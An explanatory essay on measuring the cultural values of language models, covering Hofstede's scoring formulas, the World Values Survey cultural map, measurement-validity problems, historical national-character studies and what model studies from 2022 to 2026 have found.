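Some papers give the wrong weights. *CulFiT* (2025) and *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) both have 25 instead of 35 as the second weight for masculinity, and *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) has 35 instead of 25 for power distance. These may only be misprints. But if a researcher calculated with the wrong weight and the two averages in that bracket differed by 0.8, the score would be off by 8 points.

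Individualism is a good dimension to work through. Its four questions ask how important certain things would be in an ideal job. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), 1 stands for "of utmost importance" and 5 for "of very little or no importance", so a low average means that people care a lot. Suppose two countries, A and B, have these average answers:

| Question | Country A | Country B |
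|---|---|---|
| 1. Time for your personal or home life | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4. Security of employment | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6. Interesting work | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 9. A job your family and friends respect | 2.7 | 2.1 |

For country A, the formula gives 35 × (2.0 − 1.8) + 35 × (2.7 − 1.9) = 7 + 28 = 35, plus the constant. For country B, it gives 35 × (1.6 − 2.0) + 35 × (2.1 − 2.0) = −14 + 3.5 = −10.5, plus the same constant. The constant cancels when we subtract, so country A scores 45.5 points higher on individualism.

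If people in country B are simply more inclined to call everything important, all four of their averages fall by the same amount, and the subtraction leaves the score unchanged. But the large weights magnify small differences. If one respondent in ten moves one step on one question, the average moves by 0.1 and the score by 3.5 points.

The example also shows that a dimension's name can suggest something very different from what its questions ask about. People in country A score as individualists because they care more about home life and interesting work than about security and a respected job. Someone devoted to a large family might also want plenty of time at home, and the formula would count this towards individualism.

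### The free constant

Researchers can use the constant to shift all their scores into a convenient range, usually 0 to 100. They can also use it to put a new study's scores on Hofstede's scale. A researcher who surveys matched samples in Sweden and in a country that Hofstede never covered can choose the constant that gives Sweden its published score, and then see where the new country falls.

A language model has no matched sample for setting the constant in this way. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of their own range of results at 50, whereas *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* set the constant to 0. Both choices are valid arithmetic, but the choice can determine which country a model resembles. Suppose a model scores 35 before the constant is added, and two countries have published scores of 40 and 80. Adding 10 gives the model a score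 of 45, close to the first country, while adding 40 gives it 75, close to the second.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) therefore argues that the distance between a model's scores and a country's published scores is "not identified", meaning that the data cannot determine it. Hofstede's published scores come without their constants, so nobody can look up the right ones. Asseri and Asseri instead asked a model to answer as Saudis and as Americans, and compared the difference between its two sets of answers with the difference between the two countries' published scores. The constants cancel in each subtraction, but the human scores still came from other people, other years and other versions of the questionnaire.

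The published scores also change. *Frequently asked questions*, by The Culture Factor, the company that now publishes the scores, reports that the American score for individualism dropped significantly after a revision based on a study of 56 countries. After such a revision, a model could be rated more or less "American" even if its answers stayed the same.

### How well the questionnaire works

Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the six dimensions on 22,863 people, most of them students, in 57 countries. They first checked whether countries that score high on one of a dimension's four questions also tend to score high on the other three. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, and researchers commonly want at least 0.70. Alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. The negative value means that countries scoring high on one power distance question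 tended to score low on the others.

The new scores also correlated weakly with the published ones, at 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. In 2002, Hofstede responded to similar results for an earlier version of the questionnaire by arguing that his country scores were valid, so the scales must be reliable, and that badly matched samples might explain the results. But the validity of the old scores doesn't show that a new questionnaire is reliable if its scores fail to match them. Gerlach and Eriksson also had fairly good evidence that poor matching wasn't the explanation. They repeated their consistency test on young female students only, with results nearly as poor, and their samples did reproduce differences between countries on another measure of values, from the World Values Survey.

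A bigger difficulty arises when researchers put the 2013 questionnaire to a language model and compare the result with Hofstede's published scores, because those scores come largely from other questions. Gerlach and Eriksson found that only one of the four questions that now measure power distance is similar to an original IBM question. Asseri and Asseri report that the manual contains a warning against comparing new scores with the published ones.

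The differences Hofstede originally found may still have been real. Other researchers combined many replications and found that these matched his scores fairly well, although less so over time. Gerlach and Eriksson suggest that the match may look better than it is, because researchers who failed to replicate his scores may have found it harder to publish.

### Ten questions on two axes

The World Values Survey avoids the problem of IBM employees by surveying the adult population. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel used it to make the cultural map on which Tao and colleagues placed GPT. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map:

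- happiness
- trust in other people
- respect for authority
- signing petitions
- the importance of God
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether abortion is justifiable
- national pride
- post-materialism, a preference for goals such as free speech over goals such as order and stable prices
- an index of autonomy, based on the qualities that people want children to learn

The researcher first standardises the answers. People rate the importance of God on a ten-point scale and their happiness on a four-point one, so the question about God would otherwise count for more just because its numbers are bigger. For each question, the researcher subtracts the overall average from every answer and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, whatever the question's original scale.

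The second step is principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated answers with a few numbers. Suppose that people who consider God important tend to reject abortion, with a correlation of −0.6 between the standardised scores for importance of God and acceptance of abortion. A researcher can replace each person's two answers with a position on one line from "God matters, abortion is wrong" to the opposite. This line keeps (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2, or 80 per cent, of the variation in the two answers. With ten questions, the analysis finds the weighted sum of all ten answers that keeps the most variation, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that keeps the most of what remains. Researchers usually then rotate these two axes so that each lies close to a recognisable group of questions.

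Every respondent now has two scores. A country's place on the map is the average of its respondents' scores, weighted to correct for groups that were over- or underrepresented in the survey. To place a model on the map, Tao and colleagues applied the same method to its ten answers. They left out five of the 112 countries and territories in the combined surveys because each lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions.

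Researchers name the axes that the computer finds. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) use "traditional" to mean religion, deference to authority, national pride and the rejection of divorce and abortion, and "secular-rational" to mean the opposite. They use "survival" to mean an emphasis on economic and physical security, low trust and intolerance of outsiders, and "self-expression" to mean tolerance, trust and well-being. In 2023 the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* instead described the survival/self-expression axis as a measure of how free people are from obligations to their kin when they plan their lives. None of the five indicators closest to that axis (happiness, trust, petitions, homosexuality and post-materialism) is about kin. The same announcement calls movement towards the upper right of the map "an emancipatory moral progression", which is hard to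 reconcile with Hofstede's rule that a national profile should describe and not evaluate.

However, Inglehart and Welzel made predictions that others could check. Their model predicted a country's position on the map from its wealth, the share of its workers in industry or services, its years under communist rule and its cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe. They first tried it on 64 societies with existing survey data, 12 of which were new to the surveys. On average, the predicted and actual positions fell within a circle that covered less than 2 per cent of the map. Before the next round of surveys, they published predicted positions for about 120 countries and invited others to test them. This was more than Mead had offered with her predictions about Soviet youth.

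Their success is good evidence that the positions on the map are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence about what causes them. On the secular axis, economic factors alone accounted for 33 per cent of the differences between countries and cultural zones alone for 56 per cent. Together they accounted for only 76 per cent, because rich countries are concentrated in certain zones and the two explanations overlap. Inglehart and Welzel split the difference, which they admitted was a very crude solution.

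### Countries are not people

All these dimensions summarise patterns in countries' average answers. Hofstede warned repeatedly that they do not describe differences between individuals, and he found entirely different dimensions when he studied organisations. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern among group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

A small invented example shows how badly it can mislead. Three people in each of three countries rate their trust in others and their support for protest from 1 to 5:

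| Country | First person (trust, protest) | Second person | Third person | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| C | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

The countries rank in the same order on average trust and average support for protest, so a researcher could reasonably combine the two questions into one dimension and rank the countries on it. Within every country, however, people who trust others more support protest less, and among all nine people there is no correlation. Someone who expected a citizen of B to support protest because that person had a trust score of 4 would be wrong.

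Country averages can show different patterns from individuals' answers because they can reflect things that everyone in a country shares, such as its laws, wealth and recent history. This is not a fault in Hofstede's dimensions as long as people use them for countries. It also explains why his manual requires at least ten countries, as Luther and Brown report. With only two countries, any two questions on which they differ will correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively.

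A language model does not fit in any row or column of such a table. Suppose a model has a trust score of 4. If it behaves like a country in the example, its protest score should also be 4, but if it behaves like a person in B, the score should be 2. Researchers who give a model a score for individualism assume that its answers are correlated in the same way as country averages. They can check this by testing many models, or one model under many conditions, but evidence about countries cannot show whether it is true.

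### Whether a question means the same everywhere

Comparing averages also requires measurement equivalence, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. For instance, the cultural map uses a question about whether "most people can be trusted". In 2011 Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Welzel found that people in Confucian countries take "most people" to mean a narrower circle than people in Western countries do. A Chinese respondent who says yes may be thinking mainly of people he knows, while a Swedish respondent may be thinking mainly of strangers.

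Statisticians test for equivalence by assuming that each answer depends on a hidden attitude. In the simplest version, answer = a + b × attitude, where b is how strongly the attitude affects the answer and a is the answer of a person whose attitude is zero. They check first that the same questions reflect the same attitude in every country, then that b is the same everywhere, and then that a is the same. If a is 2 in one country and 3 in another, the average answers of two populations with identical attitudes will differ by one point, and a researcher who compares only the averages will mistake this for a cultural difference.

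In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods applied such tests to the value scales of the World Values Survey and concluded that they were comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. In 2018, Boris Sokolov reported similar failures for Welzel's index of emancipative values, a later measure closely related to the self-expression axis.

Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues replied in 2021 that failing these tests need not mean that people understand the questions differently. If nearly everyone in a country picks the top answer on a scale, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The questions then seem not to belong together in that country, but only because the scale has an upper limit. They added that the indexes still relate to wealth, democracy and other national conditions as theory predicts, which would be strange if they measured nothing comparable.

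Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that existing statistical methods for scales with a few ordered answers can deal with the first problem. They also pointed out, correctly, that checking an index against national conditions assumes the index is comparable between nations. If people in poorer countries are more reluctant to tell an interviewer that God doesn't matter to them, the index will correlate with wealth even if private beliefs do not. But Welzel and his colleagues are also right that a failed test is ambiguous. It shows that something differs between countries, but finding out what takes further work, such as interviewing respondents about what they took a question to mean.

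Translation can also introduce errors. The official page for *VSM 2013* publishes user-submitted translations of Hofstede's questionnaire "without quality control". If a model answers the Chinese and English versions differently, the reason may be a cultural difference or just a loose translation.

Even perfectly translated questions can produce misleading scores if people judge themselves against those around them. Steven Heine and colleagues called this the reference-group effect in 2002. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but the usual questionnaires did not show this difference. A fairly independent Japanese woman may rate herself as very independent because she compares herself with other Japanese people, while an equally independent Canadian woman, surrounded by more independent people, may rate herself as average. When the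 researchers told people which group to compare themselves with, the expected differences became larger.

The effect would make real differences between countries look smaller than they are, so similar averages in two countries are poor evidence of a similar character. It does not suggest that researchers invented the differences. Some questions are more prone to it than others. "Are you a happy person?", which Hofstede's questionnaire includes, invites comparison with other people, but a respondent can say whether she has signed a petition without thinking about her neighbours.

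## What studies of language models have found

These questionnaires cover experiences that language models don't have, such as signing a petition or working for a boss, so researchers have to adapt them before using them on a model. Most studies use a similar procedure, but it involves many small choices, some of which can change which country a model appears to resemble.

### From a question to a nearest country

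Researchers first choose the questions. Tao and colleagues used the ten questions behind the cultural map, while *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models, used all 24 of Hofstede's questions about values and 39 from the World Values Survey. Some of Hofstede's questions make little sense when put to a computer program. The models generally answered that their health was good and that they were "sometimes" nervous or tense, and both answers counted towards their scores for uncertainty avoidance.

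Researchers next reword the questions so that the model will answer them. When the same researchers asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life, it sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an AI has no need of leisure. Averaging those answers would not describe the attitude of either a person or a program. The researchers therefore told the models not to point out that they were AIs, and asked for a number in a fixed format.

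They also gave the models a persona, asking them to answer from the perspective of "a human" or of a particular nationality, such as "an American person". GPT-4 gave a usable answer only 55 per cent of the time without a persona, 75 per cent when asked to answer as a human, and 96 per cent when an English prompt named a nationality. The models most often failed to answer questions about national pride and abortion, which also help to determine a place on the cultural map. The researchers left the answers without a persona out of their main analysis so, as in the study by Tao and colleagues, even the default answers came from a model that had been given a persona.

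Studies collect models' answers in several ways. *LLMs and Cultural Values* put each prompt to each model 12 times, always in a new conversation, and on average 87 per cent of the replies matched the most common one. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, instead recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer option. This is quicker, but *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites tests in which, for some models, the most probable option differed from the written answer more than half the time. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had the models write a percentage for every option. A model that writes "31%" beside the first option seems to be describing a population, which is different from choosing that option itself 31 times in 100.

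To place a model on the cultural map, its ten answers are first reduced to two numbers, P and Q. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) converts these to the published map's scale with the formulas x = 1.81P + 0.38 and y = 1.61Q − 0.01. If P is 1 and Q is 0.5, the model's position is about (2.19, 0.80). A country at (1.89, 0.40) is 0.30 away on one axis and 0.40 on the other, so its distance from the model is √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50.

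Finally, the researcher ranks the countries by distance and names the nearest, which can only be a country on the researcher's list. Tao and colleagues included 107 countries and territories, but *LLMs and Cultural Values* included only 11. Finland was not among the 11, so none of the paper's models could have been nearest to it.

### The founding studies

The first study of this kind appeared in 2022, months before ChatGPT. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein tested three multilingual models that fill in blanks instead of holding conversations. They turned survey questions into sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" and compared the probabilities of "important" and "unimportant". The score was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so if "important"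 was three times as likely, the score was about 1.1.

They machine-translated more than 200 such sentences into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country, such as Greek, Turkish and Korean. They then ranked the 13 countries by the models' scores and again by the survey results. If a model had picked up each people's values along with its language, the two rankings should have been similar. None of the correlations was statistically significant, either for Hofstede's six dimensions or for 11 groups of questions from the World Values Survey.

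With only 13 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But many of the correlations were negative, and the models' results also differed from one another. Two of the models were trained on Wikipedia, yet their rankings of the countries on individualism correlated at −0.14. The study tested only whether differences between languages matched differences between countries, so it could not have shown that the models were generally close to Western values.

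Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave one of the company's models 2,556 questions, most of them from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They compared the probability the model assigned to each option with the proportion of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

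Its answers could still be very different from American ones. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy.

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from each of six countries would respond. The answers became more similar to those of the country's people, but sometimes went too far. When the prompt named Russia, the model assigned a 74 per cent probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31 per cent of Russians had chosen. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have a similar effect. Even in Russian, the model's answers were more like those of Americans and Canadians than those of Russians.

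Also in 2023, *Which Humans?*, by Atari and colleagues, compared models with people around the world. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, it found that the models' answers to psychological measures were outliers in the international data and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

The best-known comparison, by Tao and colleagues, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. "Western" describes their results better than "American". The three countries nearest to GPT-4o were Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, and the three nearest to GPT-3.5-turbo were Sweden, Norway and Denmark. They list the nearest countries for four of their five models, and the United States is not among the top three for any of the four. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they varied more between secular and traditional values. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo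 were on the secular side, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and the other two were close to the world average.

Across all 107 countries and territories, naming the country in the prompt reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of the country's people from 2.42 to 1.57. That is still about as far as its default answers were from those of Uruguayans. The distance fell for 71 per cent of the countries with GPT-4o, 78 per cent with GPT-4 and 81 per cent with GPT-4-turbo. But naming the country increased GPT-4o's distance from Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48) and Taiwan (2.40 to 3.94), as it did for Finland.

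### Larger studies in 2025 and 2026

For *LLMs and Cultural Values*, researchers collected 332,640 answers in 11 languages from American, French and Chinese models, most of them released in 2024. They correlated the models' average answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 11 countries. When the models answered as "a human", the correlations averaged 0.75 with Germany, 0.73 with the United States, 0.71 with the Netherlands and 0.68 with Japan. Brazil came next at 0.35, while Egypt was at 0.14 and India at 0.10. Japan is close to the three Western countries because Japanese people answer these questions much as Germans, Americans and the Dutch do.

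A high correlation means that a model and a population rate the same things high and the same things low, but not that their ratings are equally high. A model that found everything two points more acceptable than Germans do would correlate perfectly with them. The choice of questions also matters, because the researchers had to leave out 16 on which answers varied little between countries. These included a list of qualities that children might learn at home. Among Dutch people, 81 per cent chose good manners as one of the most important, but models that answered in Dutch or as a Dutch person chose it only 17 per cent of the time, although they otherwise seemed to resemble the Dutch.

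Naming a nationality had a limited effect on a model's answers as a whole. When an English prompt asked for the perspective of an Indian person, the answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and at 0.72 with those of Americans. Asking for an Arab perspective moved the models further from their default answers, but not particularly towards those of Egyptians. The correlation was 0.48 with Egyptians, 0.57 with Indians, 0.62 with Turks and 0.67 with Iranians. The models may have been imitating a religious society in general, but the researchers did not test this.

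The models did better at ranking countries on a single question, such as the importance of religion. When the prompt was in English and named the nationality, their rankings correlated with the real ones at 0.44 on average across the World Values Survey questions. When the prompt was in the country's language and didn't name the nationality, the correlation was only 0.23. Prompts that named the nationality in the country's language scored 0.38, so switching from English to the local language made the imitation slightly worse on this test.

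Liu and colleagues compared eight models, including GPT-5, with people in 66 countries on 144 questions. Their score for a question is 1 − W ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of answer options. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to make the two distributions match, weighted by how many options each answer moves. If 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a population choose the four options, and a model gives each option 25 per cent, then 15 per cent of the people must move three options and 5 per cent must move one. W is then 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.50, and the score is 1 − 0.50 ÷ 3 = 0.83.

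The model in this invented example has no leaning, yet it scores 0.83 out of 1. GPT-5 had the best average in the study, at 0.86. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored from 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar to 0.90 for the United States, so a few hundredths of a point can separate a country the model resembles from one it does not.

Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were also among the countries closest to DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of people in all the countries and measured how well this average matched each one. The average matched Chile, Slovakia, Mongolia and most other countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Those three countries were probably close to the model because their answers are near the world average, not because the model had learned anything specific to them. The model matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich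 countries better. This comparison is better evidence of a Western lean than a list of nearest countries, because it accounts for some populations being close to almost everybody.

The same researchers also tested whether models reflect the opinions of a particular period, using 75 questions that the World Values Survey had repeated since 2005. They included only countries whose answers were about as close to the models' answers as to the world average. For those countries, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to the survey answers from 2017 to 2022 than to those from either of the two earlier rounds. Describing a model as having "American values" is therefore incomplete even when its answers are close to Americans', because opinions in the United States and elsewhere have changed since 2005.

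### Where the results agree and where they conflict

The most consistent finding is that models' default answers lean Western. Durmus and colleagues, Tao and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all found this, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* reported it too, although the studies used different questions, models and measures of distance. Nguyen and Ahmad found it again in 2026 when they repeated the test by Tao and colleagues on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such checks were rare in national character studies, so the newer field does much better in this respect. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and models released since then may answer differently.

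Studies also broadly agree that naming a country in the prompt helps, but only to a limited extent. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same for models that anyone can download. A program that searched for better prompts improved the average match further but still failed for some countries.

The results on the language of the questions are harder to reconcile. Durmus and colleagues found that translating the questions did not bring the models' answers closer to those of the people who speak the language. Liu and colleagues tested eight languages and found that translation brought the answers closer in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. For China, switching from English to Chinese raised the average score of their eight models from 0.812 to 0.837. Telling the models in English to answer as Chinese people had almost exactly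 the same effect, and doing both raised the score to 0.859.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies defined success differently. Durmus and colleagues stressed that a model's answers in Russian were still most similar to those of Americans and other Westerners. Liu and colleagues counted any improvement, and a model's answers can become more like those of Chinese respondents while still being closer to another country's. Liu and colleagues also used the survey's official translations, so the models got the same wording as the human respondents, whereas Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions and native speakers check the translations.

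The effect of the prompt's language may also depend on the model. GPT-5's score for Germany was nearly the same in English (0.883) and German (0.880), but rose to 0.913 when it was told in English to answer as a German. Chinese prompts did bring GPT-5 closer to China, raising its score from 0.835 to 0.860, so newer models do not necessarily ignore the prompt's language.

Lu, Song and Zhang found that answers differed between Chinese and English, but this does not show that the answers in Chinese resemble those of Chinese people. A model could become more collectivist in Chinese and still be far from how Chinese people answer. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* had already reported an example in 2022, when the models' answers varied between languages in ways that had little to do with the surveys.

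### Which claims the data address

All these studies provide evidence about closeness or imitation. They often also suggest something about possession, origin or treatment, usually with some caution.

| Study | Claims that the data address | Claims that the authors add or suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Closeness, for answers in 13 languages | Possession (values "embedded" in models); origin in unrepresentative training text |
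| Durmus and colleagues | Closeness; imitation of six countries | Origin in English text and North American feedback |
| Tao and colleagues | Closeness; imitation of 107 countries and territories | Three possible origins; treatment, through help with emails and other writing |
| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | Closeness; imitation of 11 countries | Origin, in part, in the uneven supply of text |
| Lu, Song and Zhang | Differences between answers in Chinese and English; effect of a Chinese persona | Possession ("cultural tendencies") |
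| Liu and colleagues | Closeness; imitation of ten countries | Origin in English and Spanish text and in present-day human feedback |

The claim that a model has values is the hardest of these to pin down, because researchers rarely make it outright. They tend to write that a model "exhibits" or "reflects" values, which could mean only that its answers resemble somebody's. Durmus and colleagues, who were more explicit than most about the limits of their evidence, pointed out that the surveys they used were not designed for language models, so it is uncertain what the answers measure. They also warned that a model whose answers shift towards those of Russians when a prompt names Russia may have learned only superficial associations with the country.

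Tao and colleagues suggest that someone who writes emails with GPT's help might unintentionally express more trust in other people, or more support for gender equality, than is usual in that person's society. This is plausible, but they did not examine any emails.

Durmus and colleagues tested whether the amount of post-training affected whose opinions their model's answers resembled. People in North America had provided most of the ratings used in this training, so one might expect more of it to make the answers more American. To their surprise, the researchers found no strong effect. This is some evidence that the raters weren't the cause, at least for that model, but it doesn't rule out the other cause the researchers suggested, that most of the text the model had learned from was in English.

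## Sampling: who or what is the respondent?

The critics complained that national character researchers drew conclusions about a population from cases that did not represent it. How cases enter a study matters more than how many there are. Suppose 10% of a country's citizens deeply resent its officials and are 20 times as likely as the others to flee abroad. About 69% of refugees will then resent the officials. An investigator who interviews 3,000 refugees will get closer to 69% than one who interviews 30, but neither will learn how common the resentment is at home.

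### Prisoners and defectors

The psychiatrist Henry Dicks twice drew conclusions about a whole nation from a group that may not have represented it. According to Brodersen, his German subjects were recently captured prisoners of war in Britain in 1942, and his Russian subjects were defectors who had just arrived in Western Europe in 1951 and 1952. Dicks interviewed them at length and repeatedly, so he probably knew each of them far better than a pollster would have. He thought submission to a dominating father explained much of the Germans' love of hierarchy and insistence on rank and title. He described Russians as swinging between servility and a wish to abolish all restraints, and as angry at being bullied by bosses and bureaucrats.

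These conclusions concern attitudes to authority, on which his subjects were probably unusual. Soldiers live under a chain of command, and a man who has just fled a dictatorship is more likely than his neighbours to be angry with its officials. Dicks was careful in other ways. He wrote that the arrogant, bigoted type of person exists in every nation, and he did not conclude that Russians would always live under communism. But this care could not make up for the lack of Germans who had stayed at home. The American sociologist Riesman (1953) recalled feeling that psychiatrists who called "the" Germans paranoid or authoritarian during the war were using science to serve chauvinism.

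A larger study of Soviet citizens reduced the problem but did not remove it. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard researchers had studied some 3,000 people who had all left the country during or after the war. The Germans had moved most of them out against their will. This made the sample better than one of defectors, because people taken by force have not selected themselves by their opinions. But it still left out everyone who had stayed or gone back. Shaw, a CIA analyst, sensibly warned readers not to infer popular opinion from another group of Soviet sources, many of whom belonged to the Communist Party or its youth league. She wrote that they might at best be representative of an exceptional group.

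### A sample with a census behind it

Wallace (1952), in *The Modal Personality Structure of the Tuscarora Indians*, began by counting the people he wanted to describe. About 600 Tuscarora lived on a reservation near Niagara Falls, and 352 of them were aged 16 or over. Wallace divided these adults into groups by age and sex and tested 70 of them, one in five, keeping the groups in roughly the same proportions. He used the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots.

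The sample was not random. A local man suggested many of the subjects, and later startled Wallace by remarking that they were the "better element" of the community. Wallace then began choosing more of the subjects himself. He afterwards found no sign that the man's choices had distorted the result, since the man had picked 43 per cent of all the subjects (30 of 70) and 42 per cent of those who turned out to be typical (11 of 26). Wallace still recommended repeating the study with people drawn at random, partly because most of his contacts lived near the man's house.

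To decide who was typical, Wallace used 21 scores from each person's test. He found the most common value of each score and accepted anything within one standard deviation of it, because he judged the test too unreliable to distinguish smaller differences. People belonged to the modal type only if all 21 of their scores fell within these ranges, as they did for 26 of the 70 adults (37 per cent). Another 16 came close, and the remaining 28 differed in important ways.

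The 37 per cent figure is low partly because the rule was strict. If each range had included 90 per cent of people and the scores had been unrelated, only 11 per cent would have fallen within all 21 ranges. Far fewer Ojibwa from Canada met the Tuscarora criteria, only 5 of 102, although some of the difference may have arisen because most of them took the test through an interpreter. Wallace could therefore argue that the two peoples differed and also that most Tuscarora did not have the modal Tuscarora personality. Better sampling could not establish whether inkblots measure personality.

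Wallace thought the Tuscarora were about as homogeneous as any society a researcher could find in the United States. If most adults in such a small community did not fit its most common type, a group of prisoners is unlikely to reveal a character shared by most Germans. Wallace recommended describing classes, regions and other groups separately in more complex societies.

### One Dane, a thousand times

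The respondents are harder to identify in a study of language models. Luther and Brown tested six models in English and Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese persona or neither. They treated each of the 36 combinations as a separate population and gave it Hofstede's questionnaire 20 times, because his manual specifies at least 20 respondents. They noted that earlier studies of models had used fewer.

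If a researcher asked one Dane a thousand times how important God is in her life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and erased her memory of the question each time, she might mostly say 3, with some 2s and 4s. The average would be an excellent estimate of her usual answer, but hardly a better guide to Denmark than her first answer.

Suppose her answers vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.5, while Danes differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2.5. If a researcher uses her average to estimate the Danish average, the typical error will be about 2.5, however often she answers. If a thousand randomly chosen Danes answer once each, the typical error falls to √((2.5² + 0.5²) ÷ 1,000), or about 0.08. A minimum of 20 respondents limits how much one unusual person can affect a country's score, but running one model 20 times provides no such limit, because every answer comes from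 the same unusual respondent.

A language model may not be like one Dane, because it has learned from text by millions of people. Each run may be more like drawing a new person from that crowd. To show this, researchers would have to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread among people. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. Nguyen and Ahmad cite work that found less variation in models' answers than in people's. In their own tests, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B gave the same answer in all ten runs to seven of the ten questions behind the cultural map, including those about happiness and trust, a level of agreement not found in any country.

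Luther and Brown's wording makes it even harder to detect a range of opinions in a model's answers. To get the models to respond, they changed questions such as "Do you feel...?" to "Does the average person feel...?" A model that had learned all the variety of American opinion should still give nearly the same answer all 20 times, because each answer would be an estimate of the same average.

They also set the temperature to 2, so that the answers would vary as much as a population's might. At that setting, a model's probabilities become proportional to the square roots of what they are at temperature 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio between them falls from 9 to 3, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The researcher has therefore chosen how much the supposed population disagrees. The average can change too. With the two answers counted as 1 and 2, it rises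 from 1.10 to 1.25, which moves a score by more than five points if Hofstede's formula multiplies that question by 35.

The spread across runs measures how consistently a model gives the same answer at a given prompt and temperature. Twenty runs are reasonable for estimating its average answer under those conditions, and Luther and Brown's averages are still useful for that. But even a thousand runs would not show what the model would answer if the prompt changed.

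### Chance, wording and the spread between models

Nguyen and Ahmad tested the effects of chance and wording separately. They gave twelve models the ten questions behind the cultural map, using ten personas based on those of Tao and colleagues. Each persona had neutral, friendly and "combative" versions, making 30 prompts. The combative versions only asked for direct and frank answers. To test the effect of chance, they also ran one of the neutral prompts ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that control the randomness in a run.

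For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(spread across seeds + spread across prompts) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation, and the spread between models is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. For example, when the Chinese model Yi-6B rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a ten-point scale, its answers had a spread of 1.95 across seeds and 1.54 across prompts. The spread between models was 2.16, so the ratio was (1.95 + 1.54) ÷ 2.16 = 1.62. Nguyen and Ahmad regard a ratio above 1 as a sign that one cannot reliably distinguish the model from the average model on that question.

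Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because of refusals. The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42 per cent) of the other 117. In the table, a higher first coordinate means more emphasis on self-expression, and a higher second coordinate means more secular values. The positions are averages over the ten neutral prompts.

| Model | Position on the map | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
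|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81, 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28, 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05, −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38, −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66, −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | 4 of 9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | 4 of 8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88, 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00, −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66, 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72, 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
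| Yi-6B | 3.28, 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude at settings that removed chance, which makes its result look better because its ratios reflect only the effect of wording. Even so, on homosexuality, 25 of the other 29 prompts produced a different answer from the first prompt. Many of these changes must have been small, since the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

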